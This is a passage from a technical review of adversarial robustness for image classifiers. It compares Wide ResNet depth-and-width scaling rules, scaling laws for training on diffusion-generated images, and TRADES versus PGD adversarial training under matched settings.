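Huang, Lu and colleagues searched much more widely, training over 1,200 networks. They tested 343 depth settings and 512 width settings, mostly using TRADES at λ = 6. Adding blocks or channels did not reliably improve robustness. The best networks split most of their blocks evenly between the first two stages and had the largest widening factor in the second stage.

They turned these results into a scaling rule with three ratios:

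- Blocks in the three stages are in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1.
- Widening factors are in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1.
- The total number of blocks and the sum of the widening factors are in the ratio 7 : 3.

They found the last ratio by shifting computation from width to depth while keeping total computation fixed. Robust accuracy rose until the number of blocks reached about 70% of the sum of blocks and widening factors, then fell quickly. The share is only 29% in WRN-28-10, which has 12 blocks and widening factors that sum to 30. Their smallest design, WRN-A1, has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3. It was more robust than their WRN-70-16, although it had a fourteenth as many weights and used an eighth of the computation.

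They also replaced the standard block's two 3×3 layers with one 3×3 layer between two 1×1 layers, which combine the channels at each position separately. They split the 3×3 layer's channels into groups, some of which receive the output of earlier groups. They then added squeeze-and-excitation, which rescales each channel by an amount calculated from the whole image, and a shortcut around the rescaling. At the size of WRN-70-16, these changes raised PGD-20 accuracy from 56.78% to 60.48% with almost the same number of weights and operations. Passing outputs between groups contributed the most, 1.98 points.

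The RobustResNets combine the new block with the scaling rule. These are the AutoAttack results with TRADES, averaged over three runs:

| Wide ResNet | Operations | Accuracy | RobustResNet | Operations | Accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 5.2 billion | 51.66% | A1 | 5.1 billion | 54.42% | 2.76 |
| WRN-34-12 | 9.6 billion | 51.97% | A2 | 10.8 billion | 55.49% | 3.52 |
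| WRN-46-14 | 18.6 billion | 52.63% | A3 | 19.9 billion | 55.84% | 3.21 |
| WRN-70-16 | 38.8 billion | 52.80% | A4 | 39.4 billion | 56.29% | 3.49 |

Training settings and computation are closely matched, and the RobustResNets have little more than half as many weights as the networks they are compared with. The shared settings may still suit the RobustResNets better. Weight decay was 2 × 10⁻⁴ throughout, and λ stayed at 6, well below Wu and colleagues' best value for WRN-34-10. WRN-34-10 reached 54.73% under AutoAttack when λ was adjusted automatically, slightly above RobustResNet-A1.

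The gain is largest with PGD adversarial training, where A1 scored 57.62% under PGD-20 and WRN-28-10 scored 52.44%. But Rice and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached 56.8% under PGD-10 with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Most of the 5.2-point gain could therefore come from a weak baseline, although the attacks differ slightly and Rice and colleagues chose their checkpoint using the test set.

Better training also narrows the gap at the largest size. Huang, Lu and colleagues raised A4 to 61.10% with a longer protocol, weight averaging and stronger data augmentation. The best published WRN-70-16 trained without extra or generated images had 60.07%, so A4's lead was about one point instead of 3.5. The WRN figure comes from the earlier paper whose method they built on, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in the table.

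### A range for the width-to-depth ratio

In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for a rule that would also work for networks with more than three stages. For each stage except the last, they divided the number of channels in its 3×3 layers by its number of blocks, then averaged the results to get a width-to-depth ratio. They sampled networks of about the size of ResNet-50, trained them on ImageNet with a fast single-step method, and found that the most robust had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32, and WRN-34-10 has 48.

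Rearranging ResNet-50 to fit this range raised its accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255 from 30.59% to 33.87%, with almost the same number of weights. Three further changes added 5.78 points: a gentler reduction of the image at the start of the network, squeeze-and-excitation, and SiLU activations. Depth and width account for just over a third of the total gain of 9.06 points. The standard deviation was at most 0.31 points at any step, and the smallest single gain was 1.03 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

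On CIFAR-10, they applied all the changes together and used the same training method for each pair of networks. The results under AutoAttack were much less even:

| Network | Training | Wide ResNet | Redesigned | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | PGD adversarial training | 48.45% | 51.96% | 3.51 |
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 51.79% | 52.10% | 0.31 |
| WRN-28-10 | MART | 50.30% | 50.81% | 0.51 |
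| WRN-28-10 | 1 million generated images | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated images | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

The abstract describes the CIFAR gains as 1 to 3 points, but three of the six are about half a point or less. The 3.51-point gain again depends on a weak baseline. Gowal and colleagues' ordinary WRN-28-10 averaged 50.80% under a similarly strong set of attacks, and measured against that model the gain would be about 1.2 points.

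The two networks in each pair have about the same number of weights but need different amounts of computation. The redesigned WRN-28-10 has 14, 16 and 3 blocks, all with a widening factor of 8. By the formula at the start of this section, it needs about 1.8 times as much computation as the original, even before counting the other changes. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra computation.

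### Where the rules agree

The table compares the designs from the three studies. It gives computation relative to WRN-34-10. The block counts and widening factors determine both this figure and the width-to-depth ratio.

| Network | Blocks | Widening factors | Weights | Computation | Width-to-depth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 5-5-5 | 10-10-10 | 46 million | 1.0 | 48 |
| Huang, Wang and colleagues, narrowed | 5-5-5 | 10-10-4 | 17 million | 0.7 | 48 |
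| Huang, Wang and colleagues, WRN-34-R | 5-5-5 | 20-20-8 | 68 million | 2.9 | 96 |
| Huang, Lu and colleagues, WRN-A1 | 14-14-7 | 5-7-3 | 19 million | 0.7 | 11 |
| Peng and colleagues, redesigned WRN-34-12 | 18-20-5 | 9-9-9 | 67 million | 2.3 | 11 |

All three studies put less of the network in the last stage. Huang, Wang and colleagues remove filters, Peng and colleagues remove blocks, and Huang, Lu and colleagues do both. The studies are not fully independent, since Peng and colleagues excluded the last stage from their ratio because of the earlier finding.

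They disagree about the first two stages. WRN-A1 falls within Peng and colleagues' range, although the two groups derived their rules on different datasets. WRN-34-R is far outside that range because it doubles the width of those stages without adding blocks. Peng and colleagues report that their redesigned WRN-34-12 beats WRN-34-R by 1.75 points under AutoAttack after PGD adversarial training. Their figures for WRN-34-R are identical to those in the 2021 paper, so they probably did not retrain that network. Their own network also uses different activations and adds squeeze-and-excitation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth and width.

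The two later studies also disagree about squeeze-and-excitation. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the standard version lowered robust accuracy. Peng and colleagues attribute this to its reduction ratio, which sets how strongly it compresses the channel information, and recommend 4 instead of 16. Yet in their CIFAR-10 test, squeeze-and-excitation raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.51 points even with a ratio of 16, so the ratio alone cannot explain the disagreement. Differences in network size or block type may also matter.

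### Holding training fixed

*NERO-Net* (2026) objects that studies based on adversarial training make it hard to isolate what the architecture contributes. Dropping adversarial training would not solve this problem here, because networks trained without it have almost no robust accuracy under PGD. Using a common training protocol would partly address it. *HERCULES* (2026) points to a standardized benchmark of adversarially trained networks from NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of small CNNs, as a shared basis for future comparisons. These networks differ in the operations inside their blocks but have the same stage widths and depths, so the benchmark cannot show where filters should go.

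Shared training settings can still favour some designs. A fairer test would tune weight decay and λ separately for each combination of depth and width, and compare networks that use equal computation as well as networks with equal numbers of weights.

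## How the best width depends on training data and compute

Most of the width comparisons so far trained every network on the same 50,000 photographs, and robust overfitting limits how long training on them is useful. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks are now trained mainly on artificial images, sometimes hundreds of millions. For these networks, the best width depends on the number of training images and the available compute.

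### Training on generated images

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from pictures. It produces a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Researchers can ask for a particular class, so each picture comes with a label. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used up to 50 million such images in the style of CIFAR-10. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023), which reused the images, reports that the diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set.

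Real images made up 20 to 30% of the training mix, and the defence was TRADES. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, list results for this recipe next to adversarial training without generated images:

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 200 | 55.27% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35% |
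| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 63.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 70.69% |

An epoch here always means 50,000 images, so 2,400 epochs amount to 120 million. If 80% of those come from a pool of 20 million generated images, the network sees each generated image about five times. In an ordinary 200-epoch run, it sees every image 200 times. With fewer repeats, the network has less opportunity to memorise individual images, which is probably why training can continue for much longer. It still sees each real image about 480 times, but real images are only a fifth of those it trains on.

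Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, used no early stopping and reported results from the last checkpoint. They also trained a vision transformer for 1,000 epochs with different shares of generated images. Robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with real images only, 73.77% with 90% generated images and 73.56% with generated images only. Real images therefore added almost nothing once 50 million generated ones were available, though this comparison does not address the charge that generated images resemble the test set.

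### Eight networks and seven sources of images

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness depends on network size and on the number and quality of training images. They trained eight Wide ResNets, from WRN-28-4 with 6 million weights to WRN-82-16 with 316 million. They trained each network on sets of 5 to 100 million generated images, making only one pass through each set, with minor exceptions.

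The images came from seven sources of different quality, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and 0 means the statistics match exactly. One diffusion model's images had an FID of 35.54 when it removed the noise in 5 steps and 1.82 when it took 20. The best source had an FID of 1.65.

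A longer run may need different settings, so they first searched for a good learning rate and batch size for each amount of data. For up to 10 million images, they used batches of 1,024 and a learning rate of 0.3. For larger sets, they used batches of 2,048 and lowered the rate to 0.2, then to 0.1 for 300 million images. Without this tuning, the effects of a badly chosen learning rate could have been mistaken for a limit on how much more data helps.

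Every network was trained with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a λ of 5, and neither value was tuned for width. When the training data were fixed at 50,000 images, wider networks needed a larger λ, so using a single value may have put the widest networks at a disadvantage. A large disadvantage is less likely because Wang and colleagues had found that 5 was the best value for Wide ResNets trained on generated images.

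### A formula for the loss

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the results with a formula that researchers also use for language models:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training images.

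To account for image quality, Bartoldson and colleagues replace B with B · (1 + FID)^ζ and E with E · (1 + FID)^ε. Their fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Because ε is positive and ζ is negative, worse images, which have a higher FID, raise the loss that no amount of data can remove and reduce the part that more data can remove.

The loss translates into robust accuracy along a nearly straight line:

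robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

This is accuracy under 40-step PGD, which tends to be about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. If network and dataset size were unlimited, the two formulas together would give a maximum accuracy of about 76% at an FID of 6.79, 84% at 1.65 and 90% at 0.

The formula has separate terms for network size and amount of data, so it predicts the same gain from a larger network whatever the amount of data. For the step from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, it predicts a gain of about 2.9 points. Wang and colleagues' results show a gain of 3.4 points, although the larger network also had more generated images available for training. The formula does not cover training on 50,000 images repeated hundreds of times, where extra width often helped less.

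Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula's main constants to 40 runs with the best images, and its quality terms to runs with images from three other sources. The formula then accurately predicted the losses for two further sources. The researchers left out runs in which networks with fewer than 100 million weights trained on more than 10 million good images, because these networks did worse than the formula predicts. Including those runs changed the constants only slightly.

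### Dividing computation between weights and images

The cost of a training run, counted in basic arithmetic operations (FLOPs), is approximately

FLOPs ≈ 7822 · N · D

The corresponding rule for language models is 6 · N · D. The attack accounts for part of the difference. Ordinary training takes about as much computation per image as three forward runs of the network. Training with TRADES and a ten-step attack is equivalent to 27 forward runs, 21 to construct the adversarial example and 6 to update the weights.

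The rest comes from convolution, which applies each weight at many positions. A Wide ResNet with the same widening factor in every stage uses the average weight at about 146 positions, with one multiplication and one addition at each. The product 27 × 146 × 2 is about 7,900, close to the measured constant. The constant would differ for a network with a narrower last stage.

For a fixed amount of computation, doubling the number of weights (N) means halving the number of training images (D). Predicted loss is lowest when N is proportional to FLOPs^0.48 and D to FLOPs^0.52, so the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computation, the best network has about 3 times as many weights and trains on 3.3 times as many images. If the depth stays the same, the width grows by a factor of about 1.7, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width.

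The formula includes only the total number of weights, so it cannot be used to choose between adding width and adding depth. The best balance between network size and amount of training data also depends on image quality. In a separate estimate, based on the lowest loss reached at each level of computation, the exponent for N was 0.56 with images at an FID of 1.76 and 0.73 with poorer images at an FID of 35.54. Adding more poor images helps little, so extra computation is better used on a larger network.

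### A record network that was too large for its data

Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 had the highest robust accuracy of any standard Wide ResNet before 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated the best network size for the same amount of training computation and chose WRN-82-8, which is half as wide and slightly deeper. The table gives the formula's terms for both networks, assuming images at an FID of 1.65, along with their measured accuracy:

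| | WRN-70-16 | WRN-82-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 267 million | 79 million |
| Images seen for the same computation | 100 million | about 340 million |
| Size term | 0.064 | 0.085 |
| Data term | 0.109 | 0.082 |
| Remaining loss | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| Predicted loss | 0.733 | 0.728 |
| Natural accuracy | 93.25% | 93.11% |
| AutoAttack | 70.69% | 71.59% |

In the loss formula, the smaller network's size term is 0.021 higher than WRN-70-16's, but its data term is 0.027 lower. WRN-70-16 would need about 23% more training computation to reach the same loss, according to the formula. The smaller network was also 0.90 points more robust under AutoAttack, and it uses less than a third as much computation to classify an image.

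The difference in predicted loss corresponds to only about 0.4 points of accuracy, less than half of the measured gap. The rest could be due to chance or to the generated images used for training. WRN-82-8 was trained on 300 million different images and WRN-70-16 on 50 million. The images for WRN-82-8 came from three sources, two of which had a lower FID than Wang and colleagues' source. However, Bartoldson and colleagues also trained larger networks with similar amounts of computation, and robust accuracy fell as size increased. That comparison supports their conclusion better because the networks shared a training recipe.

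WRN-70-16 was too large only for that amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues' most robust network, WRN-94-16, has the same widening factor and 366 million weights. They trained it on 500 million images, using about seven times as much computation, and it scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. For this run, the formula predicts about 73.6% under PGD, which suggests that the formula still works reasonably well beyond the original grid.

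### Smaller networks trained for longer

A network that many people will use may be worth making smaller than the formula recommends. Suppose the best size for some amount of computation is 80 million weights. A network with 40 million can reach the same predicted loss if it trains on about 2.2 times as many images. It needs half as much computation per image, so training takes only about 10% more computation in total. Once trained, the smaller network also needs half as much computation to classify each image.

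Halving the number of weights at a fixed depth divides the width by only 1.4, so a moderate error in choosing the width requires little extra training computation. A network with a quarter of the best number of weights would need 80 to 100% more. Both increases may be larger than estimated, because the small networks excluded from the fit did worse than predicted on large datasets.

Wu, Song and colleagues' transformers show a similar trade. All four runs used the same 50 million generated images:

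| Network | Weights | Epochs | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 74.94% |

At the reported training speeds, training the smaller network for 6,000 epochs takes slightly less time than training the larger one for 2,000. The smaller network is 0.35 points more robust, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The larger network improves by 2.77 points when it trains five times as long, so 2,000 epochs were too few for it.

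### When compute grows but the data do not

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found a much smaller return from extra computation. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 with four sizes of Wide ResNet, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16. They also varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Some runs used 1 million generated images and the others used none. For the best result at each level of computation, they fitted

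robust accuracy = 50.86 · FLOPs^0.01

Changing the unit of computation changes only the constant, not the exponent. Ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. In Bartoldson and colleagues' results, seven times the computation raised robust accuracy by 2.12 points, from 71.59% to 73.71%.

The difference is probably due mostly to the data. Bartoldson and colleagues added images as they added computation, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues spent the extra computation on larger networks, more attack steps and more passes over the same images. They found that network size mattered more in the runs with generated images, while the loss and weight averaging mattered more in the runs without them.

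Their training recipe may also have lowered their results. A WRN-70-16 they trained with an earlier study's published settings reached 59.92% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 63.58% in that study, and they could not find the reason. A curve fitted to runs with this problem may understate what more compute can achieve.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, separated data from computation more directly. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than the input does. If the score for the correct class is far enough ahead of the others, no change within the perturbation limit can alter the prediction. The share of test images that meet this condition is a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy. They used an ℓ2 limit of 36/255, much smaller than the ℓ2 limits in the earlier experiments.

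One set of experiments used subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs for smaller subsets so that every run took the same computation. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points. More epochs on the same data helped much less, and the gains shrank as training got longer. The networks could fit the training images robustly but still did much worse on test images, so a lack of capacity was not the problem.

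Prach and Lampert then added up to 1 million generated images while keeping the network the same size. Certified accuracy kept rising at first, but the gains shrank. They suggest a larger network would help at that point, although the lower quality of generated images could also be partly responsible for the smaller gains. This agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' advice to increase both network size and training data, even though the two studies use different networks, perturbation limits and measures of robustness.

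Their experiments also suggest why robustness takes so much data. They removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, and an ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly using the remaining 2% or so of the variance. A robust network cannot rely on such faint signals because a small attack can erase them. It has to learn from stronger patterns that are harder to generalise from.

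*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) compared 36 existing networks trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate was 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in network size. Larger networks also tended to have more training data, so these trends do not separate the two effects. Most of the networks were not adversarially trained, and the attacks included visible masks and style changes, so the results provide little evidence about the best width under a perturbation limit of 8/255.

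### The CIFAR-10 record

In April 2026, WRN-94-16 was still first, with 73.71%, on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by robust accuracy. MeanSparse, which modifies the same network after training, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but ranked lower because a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

ViT-L/2, a transformer that was not on the leaderboard, did better than WRN-94-16 under AutoAttack. Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% in their abstract and 74.94% in their detailed results, both more than a percentage point above WRN-94-16. The transformer has fewer weights and trained on fewer distinct images.

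More recent gains are smaller. In February 2026, Huang, Chen and Lin trained classifiers to match some of a diffusion model's internal features as well as learn from its images. This raised ViT-B/2 from 71.31% to 72.03% and a WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images from 67.31% to 67.86%. They also question whether generated images help mainly because of their quality, since they may be easier to classify than real ones. If so, FID in Bartoldson and colleagues' formula may be a proxy for some other property of the images.

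Bartoldson and colleagues predict that scaling alone will not improve robustness much further. They estimate that people classify roughly 90% of attacked images correctly, and that matching this would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited training images of perfect quality. WRN-94-16 took about 1.4 × 10²¹, so this is a very long extrapolation. The human estimate comes from three members of the research group, who classified the 2,629 attacked images that WRN-94-16 got wrong. It assumes they would have classified all the others correctly. Some attacked images no longer showed a recognisable object of the original class, so part of the remaining error may be unavoidable at this perturbation limit.

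The formula has been fitted only to Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but generated images also help on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 reached 42.67% robust accuracy with 50 million generated images and was still first on RobustBench in April 2026. Wu, Song and colleagues report 44.07% for ViT-L/2.

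## What happens to published comparisons when settings are matched

A paper that proposes a defence usually compares it with figures from earlier papers, each of which used its own training protocol. Pang and colleagues looked up the settings used for 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, some in the papers and others in the code.

| Setting | Values among the 21 methods |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 × 10⁻⁴ (4 methods), 2 × 10⁻⁴ (9), 5 × 10⁻⁴ (8) |
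| Batch size | 128 (11), 256 (5), other values from 32 to 200 (5) |
| Starting learning rate | 0.1 (14), 0.01 (3), other values or a gradual rise (4) |
| Early stopping of the training run | 2 |

The 21 methods used 19 different combinations of training settings, including schedules and warm-up. Only Mądry and colleagues' original method and two later ones shared all their settings. Weight decay alone can change a WRN-34-10's AutoAttack accuracy by almost six points, so some methods had a large advantage unrelated to the defence.

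A puzzle about early stopping prompted the survey. Rice and colleagues had argued that early stopping lets PGD adversarial training match almost every newer method, including TRADES. But TRADES also uses early stopping, and even without it, Rice and colleagues' PGD network was more robust than Mądry and colleagues' (48.6% against 45.8%). Both protocols used the same learning rate, schedule and batch size, but Rice and colleagues set weight decay to 5 × 10⁻⁴, while Mądry and colleagues set it to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

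### TRADES against PGD adversarial training

The TRADES paper reports a robust accuracy of 56.61% for a WRN-34-10 under 20-step PGD. Under the same attack, an early-stopped PGD network from Rice and colleagues scored 57.7%. That network is apparently their WRN-28-10, since the accuracy reported for each under their own attack is 56.8%. The WRN-28-10 has about 36 million weights, fewer than the TRADES network's 46 million, so a larger network does not explain the higher accuracy.

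Rice and colleagues also trained TRADES themselves and let it run to the end:

| Defence | Best checkpoint | End of training | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| TRADES | 55.9% | 49.4% | 6.5 |

PGD adversarial training leads TRADES by 0.9 points when both are compared at their best checkpoints, but TRADES leads by 0.8 points at the end of training. Comparing the best TRADES checkpoint with the final PGD network would put TRADES 7.3 points ahead.

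PGD training and TRADES have nearly equal scores on the AutoAttack leaderboard, but the PGD network is twice as wide. In the version of the leaderboard that Pang and colleagues reproduce, Rice and colleagues' PGD-trained WRN-34-20 scores 53.42% and the TRADES WRN-34-10 scores 53.08%. The wider network has about four times as many weights. When Gowal and colleagues trained PGD networks of both widths, the wider one was 1.73 percentage points more robust. Subtracting that gain would put a PGD-trained WRN-34-10 at about 51.7%, more than a point below TRADES.

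The leaderboard entries also differ slightly in perturbation limit, which is 0.031 for TRADES and 8/255 for the PGD network. Pang and colleagues trained TRADES five times at each limit and got averages of 54.28% at 0.031 and 53.94% at 8/255, so the different limit explains only about a third of a percentage point.

### The same comparison with matched settings

Pang and colleagues retrained networks with TRADES and with PGD adversarial training, both at 8/255. Their tables contain eight pairs of networks matched on architecture, weight decay and batch normalization mode. The last two columns give the TRADES figure minus the PGD adversarial training figure, in percentage points.

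| Network | Weight decay | Batch norm mode | PGD training, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack | Difference, AutoAttack | Difference, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | train | 48.51% | 48.96% | 0.45 | −2.29 |
| ResNet-18 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | eval | 48.75% | 49.06% | 0.31 | −2.03 |
| WRN-34-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | train | 48.72% | 50.94% | 2.22 | −1.64 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | train | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.64 | −2.03 |
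| WRN-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | eval | 51.93% | 53.80% | 1.87 | −1.90 |
| WRN-34-20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | train | 49.03% | 51.18% | 2.15 | −2.23 |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | train | 53.26% | 54.22% | 0.96 | −1.10 |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | eval | 53.14% | 54.39% | 1.25 | −1.19 |

TRADES is more robust in every pair. Its lead on ResNet-18 is small enough to be due to chance, but the leads on the wide networks are not. The five TRADES runs on WRN-34-10 had a standard deviation of only 0.10 points.

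Weight decay is enough to reverse this ranking. The next table shows how far TRADES leads under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10, with batch normalization in train mode, for each combination of weight decays:

| | PGD training at 2 × 10⁻⁴ | PGD training at 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES at 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.22 | −1.25 |
| TRADES at 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.11 | 1.64 |

A comparison of TRADES at its original settings with PGD adversarial training at Rice and colleagues' settings would be close to the top right cell. In eval mode, which the original TRADES code uses, TRADES scores 51.54% at the smaller weight decay, 0.65 points below PGD adversarial training.

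The settings may not match completely. Pang and colleagues state that their best TRADES networks differ from the original only in weight decay. If this is literally true, TRADES kept its 76-epoch schedule and its own random starting point for the attack, while the PGD networks trained for 110 epochs. The effect is probably small, because both schedules stop soon after the first learning-rate cut, and moving that cut made little difference in Rice and colleagues' experiments.

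A larger discrepancy remains unexplained. With the original weight decay and limit, the retrained TRADES network scored 51.85%, while the network that Zhang and colleagues released scored 53.08%. Some difference that the survey does not list therefore accounts for more than one percentage point, about as much as the advantage of TRADES itself.

Gowal and colleagues provide a separate check on WRN-28-10, with early stopping on validation images for every method:

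| Defence | CIFAR-10 only, natural | CIFAR-10 only, robust | Extra images, natural | Extra images, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

TRADES beats PGD adversarial training by just over a point in both settings, a result that Gowal and colleagues contrast with Rice and colleagues' conclusion. Gowal and colleagues averaged ten runs for PGD, but for other settings they usually trained two networks and kept the one that did better on validation data. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points, keeping the better of two networks could add at most about 0.13 points on average. MART matches TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone, but its advantage disappears with extra images.

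The choice of attack may explain why Rice and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They used PGD, and in six of Pang and colleagues' eight pairs, TRADES has a smaller lead under PGD-10 than under AutoAttack. In two pairs, it falls slightly behind under PGD-10. PGD can be much more misleading for other defences. A WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained with MART scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under their stronger attacks.

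A 2025 study by Li and others, cited in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), found that TRADES can also mask its gradients at some batch sizes, learning rates and values of λ, making gradient-based attacks less effective. Masking does not seem to explain the matched results. If it had inflated the TRADES figures, the TRADES lead should usually shrink under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients.

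### What TRADES gives up, and where it loses

The extra robustness of TRADES comes with lower natural accuracy, by 1.1 to 2.3 points across all eight of Pang and colleagues' pairs. On WRN-34-10 with eval mode, it gains 1.87 points under attack and loses 1.90 on unchanged images. Wu and colleagues showed that PGD adversarial training can similarly trade natural accuracy for robustness if researchers raise its own λ above 1. A stricter comparison would therefore tune both defences to the same natural accuracy and then compare their robustness.

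The order also reverses on two medical datasets. Teymourian and colleagues trained both defences on PathMNIST, which contains images of colorectal tissue, and TissueMNIST, which contains greyscale images of kidney cells. The perturbation limits were 8/255 and 3/255. These are the AutoAttack results:

| Dataset | Network | PGD adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | PreActResNet-18 | 50.70% | 48.28% |
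| PathMNIST | ResNet-18 | 48.41% | 18.64% |
| PathMNIST | SENet-18 | 46.98% | 18.64% |
| PathMNIST | WRN-28-10 | 49.47% | 38.00% |
| TissueMNIST | PreActResNet-18 | 48.56% | 42.71% |
| TissueMNIST | ResNet-18 | 48.66% | 42.13% |

The 18.64% entries are failed training runs. Natural accuracy and accuracy under every attack are exactly 18.64%, as happens when a network assigns every image to the same class. The WRN-28-10 average and its large standard deviation are consistent with one failed run and two that reached about 47.7%. Without the failed runs, TRADES is about two points behind on PathMNIST and six on TissueMNIST. Its settings may suit these datasets poorly, but the CIFAR-10 ranking cannot be assumed to hold on other datasets.

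### The FastAT Benchmark

The *FastAT Benchmark* retrains every method in one codebase, which removes much of the need to work out how settings differ between papers. Pan and Yao use ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and PreActResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet. Every run lasts 100 epochs, with batch size 128 and weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴. They choose checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy on validation images, repeat each run with three random seeds, and record training time and memory as well as accuracy.

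The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for eight of the 21 entries. All except the two PGD entries use single-step attacks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Minutes of training, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 117 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 43 |
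| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 44 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 32 |
| Plain PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% | 116 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 32 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 18.81 ± 0.21% | 49 |

On CIFAR-10, plain PGD adversarial training ranks 17th of 21. With weight averaging, the same defence ranks first.

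The benchmark's main claim is that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD adversarial training with much less computation. On CIFAR-10, fourteen single-step methods beat PGD training without weight averaging. But the paper says that weight averaging applies to every method, so PGD training with averaging is the fair comparison. No single-step method beats it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET is 0.11 points ahead, which is within the spread between seeds. The best single-step methods do come close to it, in well under half the training time.

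Even with shared settings, the ranking of methods depends on the attack. LIET leads averaged PGD by 56.69% to 55.05% under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 but trails it by half a percentage point under AutoAttack.

Averages over seeds can hide an occasional collapse. ELLE's average and standard deviation on CIFAR-10 are consistent with two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. It ranks last on average, but most of its runs may have been close to N-FGSM's level. A user who can check the result and retrain might accept the risk of a collapse.

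Pan and Yao report that the rankings are broadly similar across datasets. NuAT is a large exception, ranking second on CIFAR-10 and last on the other two datasets. It adds a penalty for inconsistent predictions, and a penalty strength that works for ten classes may not work for a hundred or more.

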